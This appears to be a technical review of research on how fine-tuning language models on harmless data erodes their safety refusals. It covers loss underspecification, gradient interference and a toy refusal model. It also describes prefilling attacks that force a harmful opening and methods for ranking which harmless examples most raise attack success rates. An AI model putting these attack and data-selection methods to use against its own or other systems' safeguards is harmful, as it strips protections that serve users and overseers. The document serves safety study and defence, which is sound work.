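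A model does not need a tag to mark harmful requests, because their words usually make the harm plain and an aligned model's refusals already depend on those words. But domain data contain no examples in which the target response depends on whether the request is harmful. If every prompt is a legitimate telecom question, a model can reach a low loss whether or not it would treat a harmful question differently.

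### Two models with the same training loss

The fourth step has a short proof. Take a dataset of n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) and a harmful prompt h that isn't among them. Models A and B give identical probabilities to every token of every target response. On prompt h, however, model A refuses with probability 0.98 and model B with probability 0.02. Then

L(A) = − Σ_i log p_A(y_i | x_i) = − Σ_i log p_B(y_i | x_i) = L(B)

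Prompt h appears nowhere in either sum, so the responses to it can't affect the result. With three training examples, the numbers might be:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of target response 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of target response 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of target response 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Training loss | 1.833 | 1.833 |
| Probability of refusing h | 0.98 | 0.02 |

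Two real networks can behave very similarly on the training data and very differently on h, even though each uses the same weights for every prompt. In principle, one could add a rule to model A that changes only its response to h. Large networks also have ample capacity for such differences. Qi and colleagues note that networks with far more weights than they need can fit almost any data, including randomly labelled examples. The two models don't have to agree perfectly on the training data either. If they differ slightly there, their losses differ slightly, and model B could have the lower loss.

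Developers usually also compute the loss on a validation set of examples they keep out of training. If those examples are more telecom questions, the proof applies to them too, so model B would pass this check as easily as model A.

The proof doesn't show which of the two models will result from training. The loss doesn't favor either, but training starts from particular weights and makes a limited number of updates. If it starts from an aligned model, training may be much more likely to end near model A.

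This situation is an example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The paper contrasts this with cases in which good performance in training requires relying on a feature the model shouldn't use. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the label, so any well-trained model would be expected to use it.

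When training is underspecified, a model with the right behaviour fits the data just as well as one with the wrong behaviour, and arbitrary choices determine which one training produces. One such choice is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the seed could change how models performed on tests outside the training conditions, in applications from medical imaging to language processing, even though ordinary performance stayed the same.

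Fine-tuned chat models show the same kind of variation. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using harmless datasets and three seeds for each combination of model, data and settings. Within a combination, the attack success rate (ASR) differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Refusal counted as weakened if the ASR rose by at least 10 points. For 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset in the LoRA runs, whether this happened depended only on the seed.

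In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found something similar with smaller models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for four epochs on Dolly, a general-purpose instruction dataset. The model then fulfilled 73% or 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the responses. Cao and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the differences they found come from training.

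Runs with different seeds don't finish with exactly equal losses, so neither study reproduces the proof. But both show that a model's refusals depend partly on chance, even when the data and the objective are fixed.

### Reward-based training has the same gap

The two-model proof also applies to other objectives. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training prompts. If h isn't among those prompts, two models can respond identically to every training prompt and earn the same reward, yet differ completely on h. The proof also applies to DPO, because its loss includes only the prompts in its comparisons. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that vulnerability to jailbreaks increased under DPO as well as SFT.

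So maximum likelihood is not the only objective that lacks constraints outside the data. SFT differs from training with a safety reward in the first three steps. On the prompts that training does include, a reward model can score whatever the language model writes. If the language model writes something dangerous, training can make that response less probable without an example of the ideal answer.

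RLHF usually has another component that SFT lacks. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisation model with the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model (the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started), and β sets the strength of the second term. Averaged over the responses of the model in training, the second term is β times the KL divergence of p from p_ref, so it penalises moving away from that starting model.

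Stiennon and colleagues used this anchor to stop the model from collapsing into one style of response and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had learned to score, not as a safety measure. It applies only to the training prompts, so it doesn't formally constrain the response to h. It may still help indirectly, since limiting changes on some prompts can limit how far the shared weights move.

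### What the starting weights contribute

Domain fine-tuning normally begins with an aligned model, which brings its earlier safety training with it. One could therefore say that the process does contain information about safety, stored in the weights. Qi and colleagues make the starting point visible in their formula:

minimise over Δθ: Σ_i − log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ)

The aligned weights are θ, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. In training example i, s_i is the system prompt, u_i is the user message and a_i is the target response. The effects of safety training are in θ, and they influence the first update because the gradient depends on the model's current predictions.

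The formula contains no penalty for a change that removes refusals. If one Δθ keeps every refusal and another removes them all but lowers the loss by an extra 0.001, the second is the better solution by this measure. A safety signal can be in the objective, the data or the starting weights. Domain SFT on an aligned model has one only in the starting weights, and no term in the loss preserves it.

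What protection there is comes from the training procedure. A low learning rate and a small number of updates keep the weights close to where they began. It also matters how predictable the target responses are. In the extreme case, the model trains on responses that it has written itself, sampled according to its own probabilities. The average SFT update is then

Σ_y p(y | x) × ∇log p(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

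The first equality holds because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. At the start of such training, the updates cancel on average, although individual batches still move the weights at random.

Fraser and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They kept the questions from Dolly and from Alpaca, another instruction dataset, but replaced the human- or machine-written answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B. Then they fine-tuned the same model on them with the usual loss. The model fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on the original answers. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, though further training made it slightly less safe. They conclude that the damage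 depends mainly on new content or formatting in the data, and less on the mechanics of fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the likelihood loss can leave a model's existing behaviour mostly intact, but weaker evidence about aligned models. The paper describes its two open models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have had less safety training to lose.

### Permitted, but not implied

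Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models that initially refused, and their results varied widely under a single objective. Refusal weakened, by their 10-point definition, in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After 200 updates on Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When it was trained instead on school mathematics problems, for 200 updates with the same settings, it still refused.

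Training on the likelihood loss can reduce safety, but the loss alone doesn't determine whether it will, because both runs used the same loss and had different outcomes. Chance can't explain the whole pattern either, since training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main chat models, while training on the mathematics problems weakened it in only one of those models.

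## How training on harmless examples changes answers to harmful requests

Qi and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2023. To test whether customers could accidentally damage a model's safety training, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two datasets that stood in for a customer's own data. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, while OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of epochs.

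They tested each model on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts before and after training, counting only responses with the top harm score. Each dataset had its own system prompt, which they used in both tests, so the same model has slightly different starting rates:

| Model | Dataset | ASR before | ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
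| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca raised the count from one prompt to 53. After training on any of the harmless datasets, both models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test them against each other.

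Large public datasets can contain some harmful examples even after cleaning. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard over a cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of the examples. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to filter out malicious prompts and explicitly harmful content, but one epoch on Alpaca still raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7b-Chat on AdvBench from 0% to 34.6%. The keyword filter may have missed a few harmful examples, but they are unlikely to explain a rise that large, especially since school mathematics problems had a similar effect on the same model.

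### How an update on one prompt reaches another

The loss on harmless data doesn't include any harmful prompt, but each update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Take a training example with prompt x and target response y, and let r be a refusal of some harmful prompt x′. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights θ to

θ_new = θ + η ∇log p(y | x)

For a small step, the change in any smooth function of the weights is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Applied to the log-probability of the refusal, it gives

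change in log p(r | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(r | x′) · ∇log p(y | x)

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight contributes a positive amount if moving it in one direction makes both responses more probable, and a negative amount if it makes one more probable and the other less. With billions of shared weights, there is no reason to expect these contributions to cancel exactly. If the total is negative, training on the harmless example makes the refusal less probable. He and colleagues use the same approximation, written in terms of losses.

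Swapping the two examples does not change the inner product, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states in a theorem. So if training on an answer to x lowers the log-probability of refusing x′, training on that refusal lowers the log-probability of the answer by the same amount, to first order. Developers know the second effect as over-refusal, where a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests.

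*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about over-refusal, uses a more detailed version of the formula, due to Ren and Sutherland. For the first token of the response, it reads

change in log p(· | x′) ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's scores, which equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. K measures how much a change in the scores on x carries over to the scores on x′. A converts the resulting change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. According to the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), K reflects how similar the model's gradients are for the two inputs and stays relatively stable during training, while G changes as the model learns.

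A harmless example should therefore affect refusals most when K and G are both large. K is large when the model processes the example much as it processes harmful requests, and G is large when the target response differs from what the model would have written. The formula describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Real training runs take many steps and usually rescale the gradient, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

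### A toy model of refusal

An invented model with only two weights shows how refusals can disappear while the training loss barely changes. Let h be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let

probability of refusing = sigmoid(b + a × h)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). The weight b sets a general tendency to refuse, and a adds to it when the prompt is harmful. With b = −2 and a = 5, the model refuses 12% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones.

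Now train it on harmless prompts with ordinary answers. The loss for each example is −log(1 − probability of refusing). Its gradient for b is the probability of refusing, 0.119 at the start. Its gradient for a is the same number times h, which is zero. So a stays at 5 while b falls:

| b | Harmless prompts refused | Training loss | Harmful prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.953 |
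| −3 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.269 |

At b = −5, the loss has fallen by only 0.12, and the model now answers almost all harmless prompts. It has also gone from refusing nearly all harmful prompts to refusing half of them. With a step size of 1, b reaches −3 after about 13 updates and −5 after about 143.

The general formula agrees with the table. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − 0.953 = 0.047 for the log-probability of refusing a harmful prompt and −0.119 for the log-probability of the harmless answer. For a step size of 1, the formula predicts that the log-probability of refusing will change by the product of these gradients, −0.0056. The exact change is −0.0060.

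Each update lowers b by the model's probability of refusing the training prompts. If the model had started with b = −6 and a = 9, it would still refuse 95% of harmful prompts but only 0.25% of harmless ones, so the first update to b would be about 48 times smaller. Harmless prompts that look suspicious produce larger updates. With the original weights and h = 0.4, the model refuses half the time, so training it to answer lowers b by 0.5 and a by 0.2 in one step. This lowers the score for harmful prompts, b + a, by 0.7, about six times as much as a step on an ordinary harmless prompt.

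*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a comparable result for full language models, assuming that the relative pattern of influence between prompts stays roughly constant during training. Part of the calculated change comes from the model's own predictions, which SFT pushes down in proportion to their probability. This push is stronger when the aligned responses are less varied, as they would be if the model nearly always used the same stock refusal. The formula also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an acceptable response. This factor is small when refusal is nearly certain and largest at p = 0.5. It appears in the toy model too, where successive one-point drops in b lower the refusal rate by 7, 15 and 23 percentage points.

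Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, observed something similar in real models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in its weights a danger direction. They found a safety direction the same way, by training on safety preferences. They tracked three models during fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all or slightly backwards along the safety direction. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, most of the movement came early and lowered an automatic safety score only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed.

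The toy model has the same curve when plotted against b, but not when plotted against the number of updates, because its refusals fall fastest at the start. Cao and colleagues found an early drop in refusals. In their runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 9 points in the first 25 of 200 updates, out of a final rise of 22 points.

The toy model also oversimplifies what changes inside the network. Its scores for harmless and harmful prompts fall together, because both include b. Cao and colleagues measured how harmful each request appeared in the language model's internal state just before the answer began. After damaging fine-tuning, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless ones, while the harmless ones stayed where they were. In the toy model, that would be closer to a fall in a than in b.

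### Which harmless examples do the most damage

If influence depends on the gradients, some harmless examples should be much worse than others. He and colleagues tested this by ranking the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with two measures of similarity. The first compared the model's internal representation of each example with its representations of harmful requests and answers. The second compared gradients. For an example with gradient g, the score was

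score = g · g_harm − g · g_safe

where g_harm is the average gradient for a few harmful answers and g_safe the average for safe responses to the same requests. By the first-order formula, this difference estimates how far training on the example raises the probability of a harmful answer relative to a safe one.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time for five epochs, or 25 updates, and tested it on AdvBench. The results are averages over five seeds:

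| 100 training examples | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, random lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca, random mathematics | 56.3% |
| Alpaca, highest gradient score | 66.5% |
| Alpaca, most similar representations | 71.0% |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 65.8% |

The most damaging harmless examples were thus about as bad as openly harmful ones. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest gradient scores gave an ASR of only 3.8%. The subtraction in the score was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, the top 100 gave an ASR of 4.9% and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%, the reverse of what they expected. They suspected confounding factors. One possible factor is that an example can make both a harmful answer and a refusal more probable, so its similarity to harmful answers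 would do little to predict which one the model gives.

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that format matters, because it kept the same 100 examples and changed only the format of the answers. Gradients also support this. The gradients of lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of harmful examples, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, while random selections averaged about −0.04. These values are small, but many small updates in the same direction add up. He and colleagues also suggest that lists change how responses begin, so that "1. The first step is" replaces the start of an apology.

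The finding about mathematics has held up less well. He et al. trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and got an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0%, although the model's accuracy on such problems rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. The newer chat models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned mostly kept refusing, even after 1,600 GSM8K examples, except for OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data raised harmful compliance more, by a median of 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions. It therefore seems unwise to treat mathematics as dangerous in general.

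The 100 examples, which He and colleagues selected using Llama-2-7b-Chat, have had mixed results on other models too. Training Llama-3-8B on the representation-based set gave an ASR of 57.0%, against 25.9% for random examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues later trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a top-100 Alpaca set from this work. The model's average harm score on AdvBench was 1.59 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary cleaned Alpaca. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the scores were 1.04 and 1.00, both close to a clear refusal on every prompt.

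Their result for ordinary Alpaca is hard to reconcile with that of Cao and colleagues, who found clear damage to the same Llama model. The two teams used different versions of Alpaca, amounts of data and scoring methods, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

#### Similarity to the safety training

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that refusals are more fragile when the examples that originally taught the model to refuse resemble the later fine-tuning data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team trained its own aligned models from Llama-2 base models. For each later task, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of the task data, and the same number of the least similar.

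On harmless data, the largest gap between similar and dissimilar safety data came from Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples. After training on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, the model with similar safety data gave unsafe responses to 80.3% of the test prompts, compared with 70.0% for the model with dissimilar data. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because models with similar safety data were already less safe before the task training, with an average unsafe response rate of 16.7% against 10.3%. For Llama-2-7B, the starting rates were almost equal and the gaps were smaller, 5.0 points after Alpaca and 3.3 after SAMSum. In one setting, with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, randomly chosen safety data led to more unsafe responses than either similar or dissimilar data. Similarity to the safety data probably matters, but these results suggest a modest effect.

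The same team found larger differences by choosing fine-tuning examples that resembled one another. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and took 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. Training on these gave an unsafe-response rate of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method selected. For Dolly the figures were 68.7% and 52.3%. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* favours the uniformity of the examples over their list format as the explanation. Similar examples produce similar gradients, which add up instead of cancelling. However, the similar Alpaca examples were also lists, so that comparison can't separate the two explanations.

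#### Scoring every example

Picking the worst 100 examples leaves open how risky the rest of a dataset is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every example a score. They computed the weight update that the example would cause, measured how far it pointed in the danger direction, and subtracted how far it pointed in the safety direction. Then they ranked the dataset, took five groups of 1,000 examples from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the ASR for each group was:

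| Ranking | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger minus safety direction | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Gradient score of He and colleagues | 3% | 29% | 39% | 22% | 16% |

Across three models, two datasets and two ways of defining the danger direction, the new score ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 cases. The older gradient score did so in one of six. Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for its 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The method depends on the starting weights, though. Computing the scores from a less sensitive set lowered the attack success rate of the highest-risk group from 71% to 38%.

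The groups were the same size and came from the same harmless dataset, but their examples moved the weights in different directions.

### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

In the toy model, the push against refusals was proportional to how often the model refused the training prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues studied this idea in real models. They point out that harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Harmless fine-tuning can do the same if the model initially refuses some harmless prompts by mistake and the dataset contains ordinary answers to them. The model might learn to answer only prompts of that kind, or it might become less inclined to refuse in general.

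In these experiments, the change carried over to harmful requests only when the model initially refused a large share of the training prompts and no simple surface cue set those prompts apart. In the clearest comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset, which had no easy cue, and 94% in another, which did. Its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 0.69 after training on the first and 0.05 after training on the second. A third dataset also had no easy cue, but the model initially refused only 33% of its prompts, and the ASR after training was 0.11. Each figure comes from a single seed, and any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The gap between 0.69 and 0.05 is unlikely to be noise, but smaller differences between the datasets could be.

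A cue protects refusals because the model can fit the data by learning about the cue. Suppose the toy model has a third weight, c, for a cue of strength s that appears in the training prompts but not in harmful requests. Each update then lowers b by the probability of refusing and c by s times as much. If s = 3, the cue accounts for 90% of the change in the training prompts' score. When that score has dropped by 3, b has dropped by only 0.3, and the model still refuses 94% of harmful requests. Without the cue, the same improvement on the training prompts would have cut the refusal rate on harmful requests to 50%.

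In another experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues varied only the first condition. They compared four datasets of 100 examples each. The target responses were the same in all four, but the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts. After training, the average harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. They again used only one seed per dataset, but the scores rise in the predicted order, and the content of the responses can't explain the differences because it was identical.

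This explanation fits datasets that provoke many mistaken refusals better than it fits ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused only 2% of the top-100 Alpaca examples from He and colleagues' work. Training may push against refusals more strongly than that figure suggests, because a model can give some probability to a refusal without writing one. Still, mistaken refusals probably don't explain all the damage from everyday data. Guo and colleagues instead examine the mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals.

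## Where refusal sits in the model and why it is easily displaced

Aligned models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI prompts, and that a version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. If safety training mostly teaches such openings, later fine-tuning can undo it by changing a handful of tokens. Other researchers have looked for refusal in the weights and disagree about how separate it is from everything else the model has learned.

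### The first few tokens

To see what safety training had changed, Qi, Panda and colleagues paired the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer, token by token, to an aligned model and to the base model behind it. At each position k they measured how far apart the two sets of predictions were:

KL( p_aligned(· | x, y_1..y_{k−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_1..y_{k−1}) )

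For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The paper's name for this is shallow safety alignment.

A shallow change is enough in ordinary use because, by the chain rule, the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.000001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to less than one in a million, so the model looks very safe in tests. But because the second factor is still 0.9, the model will probably complete the harmful answer if something gets it past the opening.

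One way to displace refusal is to write the first tokens of the response for the model and let it continue. Without a forced opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the harmful requests. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the attack success rate was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%.

Conversely, forcing a response to open with a refusal makes it less likely to be harmful, even in models without safety training. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts this way rarely goes on to help, and the base model learned that pattern from pretraining. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few refusal openings more probable.

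The usual training steps don't push the change deeper into the response. People writing SFT examples don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores the language model's own responses, and a language model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

### How fine-tuning moves the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss and gradient at each token position. At the start, both were much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest, because the aligned model gave compliant openings a very low probability. The model's predictions on new harmful requests also changed most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

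Harmless data also produced large early gradients, but for a different reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The team fine-tuned it on SAMSum, the chat-summary dataset, and on SQL Create Context, a set of questions answered with database queries. The target responses in both begin with the answer itself, and the model assigns low probability to such openings. The paper suggests that the resulting large updates also disturb the refusal openings.

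The timing fits this explanation. The ASR was already 13.6% for the database queries and 22.1% for the summaries after 10 updates, and it was 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates prevented most of the damage on both datasets. A loss that penalises changes to the first five tokens also prevented most of the damage for the database queries, but it barely helped for the summaries unless the learning rate was raised gradually too.

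The team also found support in a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they trained to recover from bad openings. In half of the safety examples, the response began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When this model was forced to begin its response with 5 harmful tokens, its ASR was only 2.8%. After later fine-tuning on SAMSum, its ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the new model had also received extra safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised its ASR to 55.2%.

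### Which weights refusals are sensitive to

Guo and colleagues study the same problem by analysing the model's weights. They argue that safety training teaches a model to route its internal representation of a harmful request towards a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the representation in place. They mainly use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights.

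Let g be the gradient of log p(refusal | harmful prompt) with respect to the weights. The study averages g gᵀ over 100 harmful prompts with refusals as targets, which gives a matrix F. If fine-tuning changes the aligned weights by a small amount Δ, then

KL(aligned model ‖ changed model) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

This is exact to second order when F averages over the model's own responses, and approximate when it averages over the fixed refusals instead. Moving a distance α along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ changes the predictions by about ½λα², so the predictions are more sensitive in directions with larger eigenvalues. With α = 0.1, the change is about 0.5 for λ = 100 and 0.005 for λ = 1.

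Guo and colleagues computed a matrix for each module in each layer of the Llama model and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues of each. The top direction accounted for 0.491 of their sum for refusals, compared with 0.271 for SciQ, a set of science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. Refusals thus depend heavily on a few directions in the weights, and an update that happens to move along one of them does disproportionate damage.

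Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusals by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered them further in the middle layers but raised them in the last few. In the last layer, the largest eigenvalue of the down projection grew 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions. The down projection is the final matrix in the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.

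This sharpening may partly result from lost refusals. F uses the gradients of fixed refusals, and those gradients shrink as the refusals become more probable. With a single target token, the gradient for its score has size 1 − p, so a drop in p from 0.99 to 0.967 multiplies the squared gradient by about 11. Safety training would lower the measured sensitivity for the same reason, especially because the 100 prompts came from the safety training set. But lower probability alone would raise the sensitivity in every layer, so it doesn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers.

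#### Copying the internal state

Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal state just before it answered a harmful prompt. They converted the state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and defined the refusal margin as the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens. In the aligned model, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

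They then copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's refusal margin, and copying in the other direction turned the margin negative. The paper concludes that the last layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. After the last layer, the model only normalises the state and converts it into token scores, so copying that state carries over almost all of the aligned model's prediction for the first token, wherever in the network the two models began to differ. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying their states had a smaller effect, which grew with depth. This suggests that later computation in the fine-tuned model can still turn an aligned intermediate state into compliance,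 but it doesn't single out the last layer.

### Whether general ability survives

Guo and colleagues report that refusals collapse while general ability declines only mildly. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca for five epochs, which is 25 updates for full fine-tuning on 100 examples. They measured general ability with several tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

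| Training | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Llama-3.1-8B MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B ASR | Qwen2.5-7B MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Qwen declined only mildly after 100 examples, but Llama lost almost a third of its margin over guessing, and after 5,000 examples it was close to guessing. Those runs damaged Llama broadly, so its lost refusals are weak evidence of any special weakness in safety training. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is better evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal more than general ability, since Llama's ASR rose by 39 points while its MMLU score fell by only 3.

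Additional safety training before fine-tuning didn't prevent the collapse. A version of Llama trained on 256 additional safety examples went from 0% to 85.7% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. A version trained on about 10,000 safety examples reached 59.6%, and one aligned with DPO reached 67.0%.

The same study presents evidence that the damage doesn't come only from a few harmful-looking examples. It ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers and trained the original Llama model on the 100 with the weakest match. The ASR was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. The study concludes that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it.

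That inference depends on how accurately the ranking measures conflict. The first method doesn't subtract similarity to safe responses, a step that He and colleagues found essential to their gradient score. Examples with truly low conflict might do less harm, as the lowest-scoring examples did in their experiment on a different model.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety training adds something separate to the weights, developers could protect it by keeping later updates away from it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives some grounds for expecting this. Its experiments mainly used small models and artificial data. Each input combined an operation with an object, much as "design" can be paired with "bike" or "bomb", and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe.

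Jain and colleagues found that safety training made only a small change, ΔW, to the original weights, W. The change acted strongly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that W couldn't produce, so the internal states for unsafe inputs formed a separate cluster. When the researchers scaled the change up, using W + αΔW with α above 1, a model with SFT safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe inputs.

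Llama chat models showed similar clusters, but the study compared them with pretrained base models, which differ from them by much more than safety training. It also tested jailbreaks, not later harmless fine-tuning. Still, if refusal depends on a small addition to the weights, later training could weaken it without destroying what the model learned in pretraining.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an addition can be isolated. For five Llama and Qwen models, they extracted the strongest directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. This part improved performance on mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions did. It also made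 the model trained on harmful answers more harmful.

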